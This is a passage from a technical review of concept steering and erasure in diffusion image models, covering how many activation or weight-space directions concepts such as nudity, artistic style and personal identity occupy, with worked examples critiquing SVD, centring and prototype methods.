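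Results with a separate vector for each token are stronger evidence that a concept occupies several directions. FLUX.1 [schnell] has 512 text positions and 19 blocks that keep text and image separate, which gives 9,728 vectors per concept. In a variant of SHIFT that steers the output of attention, separate vectors lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.3 to 15.9, while one vector averaged over all the tokens lowered it to 22.8 at the same nominal strength. The separate vectors also changed pictures of the five retained concepts more, so some of their advantage may come from a stronger intervention. Comparing the two methods at equal damage to the retained concepts would show how much of the advantage comes from the additional directions.

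On I2P, SHIFT reduced nudity detections in FLUX.1 [schnell] from 612 to 105. Wu and colleagues also counted 612 detections for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, where CASteer left only 24. The two methods steer at different sites and strengths, so this gap doesn't show that nudity has more dimensions in FLUX. Stronger steering without the prompt-similarity factor left only 52 detections, but the images matched their prompts somewhat less well.

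### Where to steer

A single direction can work well at one site in a model and badly at another. In one of Gaintseva and colleagues' tests, steering the keys and values of cross-attention lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 74.3 to 62.8, while steering its output lowered the score to 48.7. When they steered parts of the network outside cross-attention, the images became incoherent.

But cross-attention is not always the best site. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied choices that the prompt leaves open, such as the gender of the person in "a photo of a person". They generated images from such prompts, labeled them with a classifier, and trained a linear probe on the activations at each layer and step. They used the probe's weights as the steering direction. To balance the results, they steered each batch of images towards a randomly chosen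 value, such as "man" or "woman".

The bias score is the distance between the actual and desired shares of each value. For gender in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score was 0.564 without steering, 0.365 with steering after cross-attention and 0.085 with steering after self-attention, in which image patches exchange information. For two values that should be equally common, these scores correspond to splits of about 90 to 10, 76 to 24 and 56 to 44. Steering after self-attention also worked better for age and race.

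Zaleska and colleagues suggest that this happens because a prompt that doesn't mention gender gives cross-attention no information about it, so the choice must come from the starting noise. One part of the noise may favour a certain hairstyle and another may favour lipstick, and self-attention combines these cues into one consistent person. A direction applied at cross-attention may therefore fail to erase a concept that the image network adds by itself. CASteer's success on I2P suggests that most of the nudity there comes from the text, even when the prompt doesn't name it.

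The choice of layers also matters, and it may explain why Zaleska and colleagues could steer outside cross-attention when Gaintseva and colleagues could not. For gender, Zaleska and colleagues steered only four self-attention layers, chosen for the accuracy of their probes. In SDXL, they steered "a photo of the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 of 70 layers with the most accurate probes succeeded in 83 percent of images, compared with 51 percent for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 raised the success rate to 91 percent but changed the rest of the image much more.

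Adding a vector at the bottleneck, where this line of research began, has worked less well in recent tests. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained small models on pictures of two overlapping shapes, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". They froze each model and used example images of a target combination to learn one vector, which they added either to the text embedding or to the bottleneck. In the text embedding, the vector produced the right combination more than 90 percent of the time, even when all four attributes had to change. In the bottleneck, accuracy fell as more attributes had to change.

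Wang, Belkin and Wang found a similar weakness on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They learned a direction for each class and used it to steer images toward that class. Steering a block just before the bottleneck moved 97.9 percent of images into the target class, compared with 95.4 percent for a block after it and 47.4 percent for the bottleneck itself. They suggest that the bottleneck's 4×4 grid holds too little spatial detail, and that the U-Net's skip connections, which carry activations directly from the first half to the second, weaken the edit.

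The best time to steer also depends on the site. In *SHIFT*, which changes the text vectors, almost all the effect comes from the early steps. Wang, Belkin and Wang steered image activations on CIFAR-10 with the learned directions alone, and got 24.2 percent accuracy when they steered in the first half of the steps and 90.2 percent when they steered in the second half. They had learned their directions from images with little noise, and these directions align poorly with those at high noise.

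Training data also limits what steering can control. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that when the training captions described fewer than two of the four attributes, average accuracy fell below 30 percent, even with steering. The training images showed the colours and shapes that the captions left out, but without words for them the models hadn't learned to control them separately. But steering sometimes produced combinations that prompts could not. When no training image had a square in front, a vector in the text embedding still put a square there more than half the time.

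### Choosing a better direction

When a mean-difference direction fails, a different single direction may still succeed. Wang, Belkin and Wang steered a model trained on ImageNet images, without labels or captions, towards the kuvasz, a large white dog. Their mean-difference direction was the average activation for kuvasz images minus the average for all images. Steering with it produced a recognizable kuvasz 6.2 percent of the time, compared with 30.5 percent for a learned direction. The learned direction also produced dogs in more varied poses than the mean difference, which mostly produced dogs standing in profile.

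To learn the direction, they train a model to distinguish activations for the target from all others. For each example, they compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases the model's prediction. They use these gradients to give the most informative directions more weight, then train the model again and repeat. Finally, they find the main directions among the gradients and build a single vector from one, three or five of them, so the steering itself uses only one direction.

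A simple case shows why this can help. Suppose a concept raises two activations by 1 each, so the mean difference δ is (1, 1). The first activation also varies for unrelated reasons, such as the dog's pose, and has a variance of 4, while the second has a variance of 0.25. If both classes have normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the direction that best separates them is Σ⁻¹δ. Here, that divides each entry of δ by the activation's variance, giving (0.25, 4). The class averages are 0.97 standard deviations apart along (1, 1) and 2.06 apart along (0.25, 4). The concept is one-dimensional either way, but the mean difference gives too much weight to the noisier first activation.

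The kuvasz result comes from one dog breed, the hardest of the four ImageNet classes in the study. Learned directions also don't always outperform averaged mean differences. In the attention variant of *SHIFT*, a direction taken from a linear classifier reduced Snoopy's CLIP score to 23.9, while the averaged mean difference reduced it slightly further, to 22.8.

A direction that works well for adding a concept may also work poorly for erasing it. In the example above, projecting out (0.25, 4) leaves the class averages 0.94 apart, so a linear probe can still detect the concept, while projecting out (1, 1) makes the averages equal. To show that an erasure needs more than one dimension, an experiment would have to compare erasing several directions together with erasing the best single direction, at the same site and with the strength tuned for each.

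## How many directions do paired prompts reveal?

A mean-difference direction is an average, so it leaves out whatever the individual difference vectors don't have in common. Researchers can use singular value decomposition to count the further directions in which those vectors differ. But the count for one concept in one model can range from one to several hundred, depending on the prompts, the cutoff and whether the researcher subtracts the average first. Published counts for nudity are rare.

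### From prompt pairs to a spectrum

To count directions, a researcher subtracts one prompt's vector from the other's in each pair, applies SVD to the differences, and finds how many directions it takes to reach a cutoff, which is a chosen share of the total squared length. The spectrum is the full list of each direction's share.

The 100 pairs in *PEAK* (2026), a method for erasing nudity, are typical. GPT-5.5 wrote them to differ only in nudity. One pair is "A photo of a naked woman, hyperrealistic 8k" and the same prompt without "naked".

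Even this pair is hard to subtract. The word "naked" moves every later word back by one place, so subtracting the text embeddings position by position compares "naked" with "woman", and "woman" with a comma. The result mixes nudity with the shift in word positions. Researchers can avoid this by averaging over positions, using one vector for the whole prompt, or adding the concept at the end, as in CASteer's pairs.

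Suppose the singular values are 8.37, 4.47 and 3.16. Their squares are 70, 20 and 10, so the shares are 70, 20 and 10 percent. At a 90 percent cutoff, the count is two, because the first two shares add up to exactly 90. If those two shares were 69 and 20 percent, the count would be three.

An effective-rank formula avoids such jumps. A common one is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …),

where the p's are the shares. Here it gives 1 / (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 1.85. The result is 1 if a single direction has the whole total, and n if n directions have equal shares. Another formula, exp(−Σ p ln p), gives small shares more weight, and its result here is 2.23. Neither formula needs a cutoff, but the choice between them is just as arbitrary.

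### What subtracting the average does

The average squared length of a set of vectors equals the squared length of their mean plus their variance. Centring subtracts the mean and leaves only the variance, so centring a set of difference vectors removes the mean difference.

If the direction with 70 percent in the example is the mean difference and the other two are variation around it, centring removes the first and leaves them with shares of 66.7 and 33.3 percent.

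| Measure | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent cutoff | 1 | 2 |
| 90 percent cutoff | 2 | 2 |
| 95 percent cutoff | 3 | 2 |
| 1 / Σp² | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| exp(−Σ p ln p) | 2.23 | 1.89 |

At the 90 percent cutoff, both researchers would report two dimensions. But the one who centred the data would have left out the direction that best separates nude from clothed prompts, and erasing that researcher's two dimensions would leave that difference intact.

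Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, examined this problem in language models, where each pair consists of an answer that shows some behaviour and one that doesn't. In the ideal case, where every pair differs by the same vector, the mean difference recovers that vector. Centring the differences reduces them all to zero, so principal component analysis can't recover it. Im and Li also proved that adding the mean difference to the negative examples brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector.

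Im and Li then steered the chat model Llama-7B-Chat towards seven behaviours, using multiple-choice questions. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, the model chose the intended answer 90 percent of the time with the mean difference and 68 percent with the first component of the centred differences. For self-awareness, the rates were 80 and 32 percent. Part of the gap may come from vector length, because they scaled the component to length 1 and multiplied it by at most 3, but left the mean difference at its natural length. The component's direction was also a problem, since positive and negative examples of corrigibility separated clearly along the mean difference but not along the component.

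The direction in which pairs vary most may therefore have little effect on the output, and a direction that accounts for little of the variation can have a large effect. Suppose that 95 of 100 difference vectors are (1, 0) and that the other five, which come from ink drawings, are (0, 1). A 90 percent cutoff gives one dimension, and removing it leaves the concept intact in the ink drawings. A theorem in Liao and colleagues' paper does not hold in such cases. According to the theorem, if the leading directions miss 5 percent of the total squared length, they miss at most 5 percent of each difference vector. The proof establishes this only for the average.

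Decomposing the embeddings without centring or taking differences causes the opposite problem. Suppose the mean of some prompt embeddings has length 10, and their total variance around it is 4. The mean then accounts for 100/104, or 96 percent, of the average squared length. The first component will be nearly parallel to the mean, so the spectrum will look one-dimensional whatever the prompts are about.

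In *Negation without Confusion*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) present DeRO, a method for prompts such as "a bakery with no bread", for which models often draw bread anyway. A language model writes one set of prompts that feature the unwanted object and another set that do not. DeRO applies SVD to the embeddings of each set and keeps the first k components. Park and colleagues found that keeping a single component worked best. On FLUX.1, larger values of k helped when there were few prompts, but made the results less stable and gradually worse as the number of prompts grew. They attribute this to noise in the later components.

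A first component that resembles an average prompt could produce the same result, even if bread occupied many directions. With k = 1, DeRO's formulas turn any prompt's embedding into a weighted sum of two vectors, the first component of each set, so the method replaces most of the prompt rather than deleting one direction. However, Park and colleagues found that SVD worked better than averaging the embeddings, so their first component may differ from the average more than it does in the example above.

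### How the prompts change the count

Prompt pairs that vary little reveal few directions. A set of N pairs can reveal at most N, and pairs that all add the word "naked" may reveal little more than one. Liao and colleagues varied their training prompts much more, using synonyms such as "unclothed", indirect expressions such as "in their birthday suit", and different settings such as a beach or an art studio. Pairs like these should give a flatter spectrum, but some of the additional directions would represent wording rather than nudity.

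Novello and Tonello (2026) report in *Empty Space* that the best wording also depends on the model and the method. Their method, SPACE, is a version of UCE that sets most of the cross-attention weights to zero. Both methods change the weights so that a target phrase produces the keys and values of a replacement phrase. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, both methods could erase the target "nudity". In SDXL, SPACE worked best with "nude woman" as the target and "woman with clothes" as the replacement. In Juggernaut-XL, another large model, the best target was "naked". UCE got worse with these more specific phrases, so Novello and Tonello kept "nudity" for it.

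If all three phrases had parallel embeddings, choosing a different one would do little more than change the strength of the edit. The results suggest that a direction estimated from one phrase partly represents that phrase. But "nude woman" may also work better in SDXL because it mentions a woman. NudeNet detected 24 exposed female breasts and 8 male ones in images from the unedited model.

The results also depend on the choice of prompt without the concept. Liao and colleagues pair a prompt for a nude woman in a pool with one that puts her in a swimsuit, and a prompt for a man leaving the shower with one that adds a towel. These partners are natural, but the difference vectors then contain the removal of a swimsuit or towel as well as the addition of nudity. In a test with chainsaws, they compared three kinds of partner. When they trained their method to replace the chainsaw scene with one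 that omitted the tool, a detector still found a chainsaw in 6.8 percent of video frames. The rate was 19.1 percent when the partner had an axe instead, and 28.3 percent when it contained the phrase "without chainsaw".

Noise raises the count of directions, and one source of noise is that image generators don't always follow their prompts. *D-Scope* (2026) describes a set of 80 images from paired prompts, half of them meant to show nudity. Human annotators labeled 35 as nude, 42 as not nude and 3 as uncertain, so at least five of the 40 images meant to show nudity did not clearly do so. In such a pair, the difference vector contains changes to the scene but little or none of the concept. The researchers therefore sorted the images by label instead of by prompt and dropped the uncertain ones.

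Small random differences can have an even larger effect. Suppose a concept lies on one direction, and every difference vector has a component of 3 along it. Each of the vector's 768 entries also has random noise with a variance of 0.01. The noise adds 7.68 to the average squared length, and the concept adds 9. With enough pairs, a 90 percent cutoff gives 602 dimensions and the formula 1 / Σp² gives 3.4, although the concept has only one.

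A second set of pairs can help separate the concept from noise. In these pairs, neither prompt contains the concept, and only irrelevant wording or the random seed differs, so their spectrum shows how much variation to expect without the concept. Only directions that clearly exceed this level should be counted. Adding more pairs also helps check the count, because a count that keeps growing probably includes noise or new scene content.

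### Sixteen prototypes for one concept

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, looked for distinct forms of a concept instead of perpendicular directions. They argue that one direction is enough for a narrow concept, such as Pikachu, but not for a broad one. Violence, for example, can mean bloodshed, gunfights or riots, and a method that removes bloodshed may leave gunfights and riots.

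For each harmful concept, Cai and colleagues used templates to create 400 prompts, each with a partner that keeps the scene but omits the concept. In one pair, "artistic nude silhouette" becomes "casual clothing". Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated four images for each prompt, using the same seeds for both members of a pair. They converted the images to vectors with CLIP's image encoder. Within each pair, they then subtracted every vector without the concept from every vector with it, which gave 16 differences per pair, or 6,400 per concept. Only four of the 16 compare images with the same seed, so the other 12 also contain incidental changes in pose and composition.

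Cai and colleagues grouped the differences with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The final centres are the concept's prototypes. They set K to 16 for harmful concepts, 1 for an artistic style and 2 for a character such as Snoopy. They used 100 prompts for each style or character.

The prototypes are in CLIP's image space, but the denoiser needs text. For each prototype, the method therefore learns a set of token embeddings, adjusting them over 2,000 steps so that CLIP's text vector points as nearly as possible in the prototype's direction. When a user enters a prompt, the method finds the most similar of these learned prompts. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the prediction at each denoising step becomes

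usual guided prediction − β × (prediction with the learned prompt − prediction without text),

where β sets the strength. If no learned prompt is similar enough, the model generates the image as usual.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on I2P with the prototypes of all seven harmful categories in one collection. Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, flagged 35.6 percent of the model's images before erasure and 5.2 percent after. For sexual content, the rate fell from 54.5 to 1.7 percent. With TRCE, the best of the other methods, the rates were 5.7 percent overall and 1.7 percent for sexual content.

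Cai and colleagues tested 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 prototypes on I2P's sexual prompts. From 1 to 16, the rate of detected nudity gradually fell, with a substantial improvement at 16, but the CLIP score also fell, meaning that the images matched their prompts less well. With 32 or more, the CLIP score recovered much of its loss while nudity remained low. The results for shocking content were similar, with the CLIP score recovering at around 32. Cai and colleagues chose 16 as the best balance, but larger numbers seem to have kept most of the benefit with less damage to the CLIP score. There is therefore little reason to prefer exactly 16, though the results do give good reason to use more than one prototype.

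K-means produces as many clusters as the researcher requests, so the number of prototypes doesn't measure the number of dimensions. For example, with K = 4, the vectors (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0) give four prototypes, all on one line. Sixteen prototypes could likewise lie along a curve described by one parameter.

To interpret the 16 prototypes for "sexual", Cai and colleagues compared each with every token in CLIP's vocabulary and sorted them into five groups:

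| Group | Prototypes | Examples of the closest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit female nudity | 4 | nude, topless, bathing |
| Lingerie and swimwear | 3 | lingerie, garter, bikini |
| Male figures | 2 | shirtless, wrestlers, bearded |
| Artistic and stylized images | 4 | gothic, sculpted, photography |
| Specific styles and others | 3 | pinup, curves, portrait |

Several prototypes are near duplicates; for example, "lingerie" is the closest token for two of them. Cai and colleagues label one prototype in the last group as noise and attribute another to bias in the data. Many of the rest represent clothing or photographic style, so the 16 cover much more than nudity itself.

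The prompts may also have determined some of the themes. For "illegal activity", five of the 16 prototypes concern graffiti and other vandalism. Cai and colleagues suggest that captions in the training data often associate graffiti with crime. But if their prompt templates often mentioned graffiti, the same clusters would appear whatever the model had learned.

The method applies only the prototype closest to the prompt, and its success is better evidence about geometry. It supports a union of separate forms over a flat 16-dimensional subspace, because if the concept were a flat subspace, reliably erasing it would require removing all 16 directions together. Cai and colleagues varied the number of available prototypes, but not the number applied at once.

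Some of the improvement that suggests separate forms may come from recognizing more of the harmful prompts, not from subtracting better directions. The method does nothing when a prompt falls below the similarity threshold. A prompt about lingerie might fall below it with a single prototype, but is more likely to be similar enough to at least one of 16. Testing each number of prototypes with the threshold switched off would separate the two effects.

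The settings for styles and characters are even weaker evidence, because Cai and colleagues chose them by how broad they considered each concept. They varied the number of prototypes only for sexual and shocking content. Using one prototype per style, they erased Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso together and measured the changes with LPIPS, which is higher when two images look more different. The average score was 0.44 for the erased styles and 0.18 for the others. Another method, AdaVD, changed the erased styles more (0.75) but changed the others almost as much (0.74). Using one prototype per style was therefore unusually selective, though it didn't give the strongest erasure.

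### Few measured spectra for nudity

Hardly any papers report the singular values of difference vectors for nudity inside a denoiser. Papers usually report how often nudity appears after an edit, as *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) does.

The closest substitute is Liao and colleagues' test of CleanVideo on CogVideoX-2B, in which nudity became rarer as the number of directions per module rose to four, but no rarer beyond that. They used 12 directions for two other video models, CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo. They based that number on model size, not the concept, so it is not an estimate of how many directions nudity occupies.

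CleanVideo's training also makes it hard to tell how many of these directions are necessary. It penalizes using some directions more than others, so a module with 12 directions tends to use all 12 even if fewer would be enough. Without the penalty, the share of HunyuanVideo's videos with detectable nudity rose from 7.5 to 11.5 percent. Spreading the edit over more directions evidently helped, but this may be because it made training easier.

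The theoretical part of the same paper defines a matrix whose singular values could provide a real spectrum. Each column is the model's activation for the target concept minus its activation for an empty prompt, at a randomly chosen noisy latent and denoising step. Liao and colleagues show that a few directions are enough if the singular values fall quickly. They cite earlier work that found a fast decline in neural networks, but call the rate "an empirical quantity" that depends on the concept and the model. An empty prompt would also be a poor baseline for measuring nudity, because subtracting its activation from that of "a naked woman" leaves the woman in the difference vector along with the nudity.

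## Are an artist's style and a person's identity single directions?

Removing one direction from the text embedding can take Van Gogh's style out of a picture. But an erasure that works when the prompt names the artist can fail when it names a painting instead. Most research on identity instead treats each person as a point in a space of model weights, and estimates of how many dimensions that space needs range from 128 to 10,000. For both style and identity, the number of directions depends on whether we mean a single example, such as Van Gogh's style or a particular person's identity, or style or identity in general.

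### Removing Van Gogh's style

The most direct test of a single style direction comes from *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, in which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduce a method called SAFER. They had ChatGPT write prompts that all mention one style but vary in other ways, such as "a cat in Van Gogh's style" and "a painting of a bridge inspired by Van Gogh". They model the embedding of each prompt as

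embedding = α × (style vector) + (object vector) + (noise).

The style vector is the same in every prompt, and α is its strength in a given prompt. The object vector depends on what the picture shows.

If the object and noise terms are small, the embeddings lie close to a single line. Chen and colleagues checked this by applying SVD to the embeddings of prompts for Monet's style and, separately, for airplanes. In both cases, the first component explained far more of the variation than the second.

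They then erased Van Gogh's style by projecting out one component at a time. Removing the first component eliminated all trace of the style but kept the objects in the pictures, while removing the second left the style in place. When they strengthened the first component in prompts for a sunflower and a village that mentioned no artist, swirling brushstrokes and bold colours gradually appeared. The evidence for both results is a small number of example pictures.

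Chen and colleagues also report a style-similarity score for the complete method. With a network designed to compare styles, they find the real painting most similar to each generated picture, then average these similarities.

| Erased style | Similarity to that artist, before | After | Similarity for other styles, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Picasso | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
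| Monet | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The similarity score for Van Gogh fell from 0.89 to 0.30, a larger drop than with any of the five other methods tested. But erasing Van Gogh also considerably reduced the similarity for other styles. These scores don't isolate the effect of one direction, because the full method learns its directions from paintings and can use several.

### What does the first component contain?

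The mathematical argument for a single direction contains an error. Chen and colleagues assume that the object vectors average to zero and are independent, and conclude that objects contribute nothing to the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the embeddings vary together. These assumptions make the product of two different prompts' object vectors average to zero, but the covariance depends on the product of each object vector with itself, which can't average to zero unless every object vector is zero. For example, if the object adds 2 to some entry in half the prompts and subtracts 2 in the other half, the average is 0 but the average square is 4.

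If the three terms are independent, the correct formula is

covariance = (variance of α) × vvᵀ + (covariance of objects) + (covariance of noise),

where v is the style vector. The style is the main direction only if its term outweighs the other two, and the theory gives no reason why it should.

Every prompt names the style, so α in the formula may be nearly constant. If so, centring the embeddings removes almost all of the style. The derivation assumes centred embeddings, but the published algorithm doesn't centre them, so its first component probably resembles the average prompt.

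Suppose Van Gogh's style adds (2, 0, 0) to an embedding, all prompts share (0, 5, 0) whether or not they mention a style, and the object adds (0, 0, 2) or (0, 0, −2). The prompts that mention the style then have the embeddings (2, 5, 2) and (2, 5, −2). With centring, the only component is (0, 0, 1), and removing it deletes the object but keeps the style. Without centring, the first component points along (2, 5, 0) and accounts for 88 percent of the total squared length, but the style contributes only 14 percent of that component's squared length.

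This mixed direction would still pass both of Chen and colleagues' tests. Removing it from (2, 5, 2) leaves (0, 0, 2), the object without the style. Doubling it in the plain prompt (0, 5, 2) adds (1.72, 4.31, 0), which includes some of the style. But removing it from the plain prompt gives (−1.72, 0.69, 2), a large change even though Van Gogh isn't in that prompt. Such a mixture could explain why erasing Van Gogh also affected other styles, but so could real overlap between the styles.

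Paired prompts would avoid the problem. In the example, subtracting the embedding of "a cat" from that of "a cat in Van Gogh's style" gives exactly (2, 0, 0). *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) instead compares groups of three related prompts to look for style directions that stay stable when the content changes. It does this by solving a generalized eigenvalue problem, which finds directions where one kind of variation is large relative to another.

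The same difficulty arises with identity. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) describes a method for getting a model to generate a particular person, pet or object. It uses prompts that put the subject in contexts as varied as possible, and treats the principal components of the prompts' embeddings as the subject's "core identity". The reasoning is that identity varies strongly while the contexts add only weak noise. But an identity that is the same in every prompt doesn't vary, so the average embedding would be a more natural place to look for it.

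### Several paintings, several directions

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for using more than one direction. Van Gogh painted in several ways, and no single picture represents them all. A prompt can also evoke his style without naming him, as in Fuchi and Takagi's "starry night" example. Chen and colleagues found the same failure with two other methods, SPM and MACE, and even the wording "Vincent Gogh" produced pictures somewhat like the original model's.

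SAFER therefore learns the style from paintings using textual inversion, which adds a made-up word to the text encoder's vocabulary and adjusts the word's embedding until the model can reproduce a reference painting. SAFER then puts the word into many prompts, applies SVD to their embeddings and keeps the first component. Each additional painting can contribute another direction.

Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the method on Monet. A direction from prompts containing "Claude Monet" erased the style when the prompt used his name, but not when it used "impression sunrise" or "in the style of water lily", which refer to his paintings. A direction learned from *Water Lilies* also worked on a prompt that combined the water-lily wording with Monet's name, but left traces of the style for "in the style of impression sunrise". Directions from several paintings removed those traces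 too.

The second version improved on the first by replacing one direction with a better one, so only the third version provides evidence about how many directions are needed. It suggests that one is not enough for Monet, but the evidence is again a few example pictures, and a word learned from a painting of a harbour may represent the harbour as well as the brushwork. A stronger test would measure style similarity for one, two, three and more directions, using prompts about paintings that were not used to find those directions.

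SAFER adds a painting's direction only if the painting is similar enough to the first one. This keeps out irrelevant pictures, but it may also keep out paintings in the artist's other styles, which the added directions are meant to capture.

### Why multiplying projections leaves a remainder

SAFER combines two directions, u₁ and u₂, by multiplying their projections:

P = (I − u₁u₁ᵀ)(I − u₂u₂ᵀ).

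This removes a vector's component along u₂ first, then its component along u₁. If the two directions are perpendicular, the result has no component in the plane they span. Otherwise, the second step can put back some of the u₂ component that the first step removed.

Take u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.5, 0.866), which have a cosine of 0.5. Together they span the whole plane, so a correct removal turns every vector into zero. The product of projections doesn't do this to u₁:

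1. Removing u₂ from (1, 0) gives (1, 0) − 0.5 × (0.5, 0.866) = (0.75, −0.433).
2. Removing u₁ from the result gives (0, −0.433).

A remainder of u₁ survives, with length 0.43 and a component of −0.375 along u₂. The other direction, u₂, disappears in the first step. If we reverse the order, u₁ disappears and u₂ leaves the remainder. Each further application of the pair of projections shrinks the remainder to a quarter of its length, but it never reaches zero.

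If u₁ and u₂ have a cosine of c, the remainder of u₁ has length c√(1 − c²), which is at most 0.5. Other vectors in the plane can keep more of their length. A vector perpendicular to u₂ is unchanged by the first step and keeps a fraction c of its length after the second. If c is 0.9, the method removes only a tenth of that vector's length, so adding the second direction achieves little. Directions learned from similar paintings may well have a high cosine, which makes SAFER's preference for similar paintings more of a problem.

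The correct procedure is to make the directions perpendicular before removing them. Subtracting from u₂ its component along u₁ leaves (0, 0.866), which rescales to (0, 1). Projecting out (1, 0) and (0, 1) then leaves nothing. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) does this in a method called PARSE, which edits the values in cross-attention. After an erasure, PARSE searches for new embeddings that bring the concept back. It adds a direction to the set to be removed only if a large enough part of it lies outside both the directions already removed and those of retained concepts, then makes the whole set perpendicular again.

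Chen and colleagues also multiply projections to erase two concepts at once, such as Monet's style and airplanes. The error this introduces is small if the two concepts' directions are close to perpendicular, which may be true of an artist's style and an object but is less likely for two paintings by the same artist.

### One style among thousands

The variable "artistic style" would need many directions even if Van Gogh's style had only one, because other artists differ from him in other ways. In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this variable with the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist". Their method generates about 5,000 pictures for a prompt, converts them to vectors with CLIP and finds the principal components of those vectors. For each component, it trains an adapter, a small set of weight changes that moves pictures along that component. They trained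 64 adapters for style.

Gandikota and colleagues tested how much of the variety in style the adapters covered, using a list of 4,388 artists whose work SDXL can imitate. They generated pictures with three randomly chosen adapters at a time and compared them with pictures made from the artists' names. Measured by FID, the adapters' pictures were closer to the artist-name pictures than those made with 64 adapters for styles suggested by a language model or with 4,388 style names written by language models.

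Centring is appropriate here, unlike in SAFER, because the question is how styles differ from each other. But Gandikota and colleagues chose the number 64, so it doesn't measure how many dimensions style has. The components also describe variation in CLIP's image vectors, not in the denoiser.

Another way to compare styles is through model weights. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, collected publicly available style adapters for SDXL and found the main directions the adapters share in each layer. They then rebuilt each adapter from these directions alone. Across ten styles, the average CLIP score was 19.73 with the original adapters and 19.83 with the rebuilt ones.

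The styles therefore seem to differ within a fairly small part of weight space. However, specifying a style can take many numbers for each shared direction, because each rebuilt adapter still has its own matrix of coefficients. CLIP scores may also miss small changes in brushwork.

### A person as a point

In the largest study of identity, *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) trained about 65,000 versions of one model, each to draw a different person. They started from Realistic Vision, a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each person, they generated ten pictures from a photograph in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and trained an adapter to reproduce that face when the prompt contained a special word.

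Each adapter has 99,648 numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Dravid and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the whole collection. In the resulting space, which they call weights2weights, a person is

average adapter + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + βₘwₘ,

where the w's are the principal components and are the same for everyone. The list of β's specifies the person. Choosing new values at random produces an adapter for someone who was not in the collection, and that person looks consistent from one picture to the next.

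In this space, a person's identity is a position, and an attribute such as a beard is a direction. Dravid and colleagues found the direction for an attribute by training a linear classifier to separate adapters for people with and without it. Moving any person's point along that direction adds the attribute and changes little else.

The best number of components depended on the task. Editing attributes worked best with 1,000. With only 100, a goatee edit relied partly on skin colour, and with 10,000 it could also change the person's eyes or clothes. Representing a new person from one photograph worked best with 10,000, because 1,000 were too few to produce a consistent identity and 20,000 overfitted and produced distorted faces.

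They tested this choice on 100 new faces, using a face-recognition network to measure how similar the generated person was to the original. With one photograph, the method using 10,000 coefficients scored 0.64, while ordinary adapter training scored 0.43. Ordinary training scored 0.69 when given several photographs. Limiting the adapter to directions in which people are known to differ therefore produced a much closer likeness from a single photograph.

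A point does define one direction, the line from the average adapter to that person, but removing this direction would affect other people too. Suppose the average is at zero, person A is at (3, 1, 0) and person B is at (2, 0, 2). Removing A's direction moves B to (0.2, −0.6, 2) and reduces B's squared length by 45 percent. If the first coordinate represents a beard, B loses most of the beard. To erase A alone, a method needs to change only the region near A's point.

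Dravid and colleagues did not test erasure. Their adapters add people the original model had not learned to depict, so their results don't show how a model stores a celebrity it learned during its original training.

### How many dimensions separate people?

The figure of 10,000 includes more than the differences between people. *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 64,974 adapters in the same collection represent only 9,256 people, with a median of six adapters each. Dravid and colleagues had deliberately treated different photographs of one person as different identities, because a person can look very different from one photograph to another.

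If we average each person's adapters, the resulting 9,256 points can differ along at most 9,255 dimensions. A 10,000-dimensional subspace therefore has at least 745 dimensions that don't separate these averages. Those dimensions represent changes in one person's appearance or random differences between training runs.

Grävinghoff and colleagues also trained a neural network on about 5,700 of the adapters to compress them into a new representation and reconstruct them. In this representation, the first principal component accounts for only 3.1 percent of the variance, the first ten for 11.9 percent and the first 256 for 40.9 percent, so no small set of directions dominates. But as in the earlier example with random noise, a flat spectrum doesn't prove that all the directions matter for identity.

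256 components were enough to generate people who differed clearly in age, gender, hair and colouring. Reproducing a particular person takes more dimensions than generating a plausible one, because any point in the right region produces a plausible person.

Attributes such as baldness again had workable directions, both in the new representation and in the original weights. The edits made clear changes for gender and glasses but almost none for an oval face. Grävinghoff and colleagues fitted 79,872 numbers to only about 5,700 examples, and note that the data therefore don't determine a unique direction.

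*HyperLoRA* (2025) uses a much smaller space. Its networks generate SDXL adapters from portraits, and each adapter is a combination of learned basis elements. With the size of this space set to 128, the adapters could still reproduce faces without obvious loss. This test deliberately overfitted a set of faces, so 128 may not be enough for new people. Part of the gap between 128 and 10,000 may also exist because HyperLoRA learns its basis to draw faces, whereas principal components describe all variation among the adapters, including variation that doesn't affect the picture.

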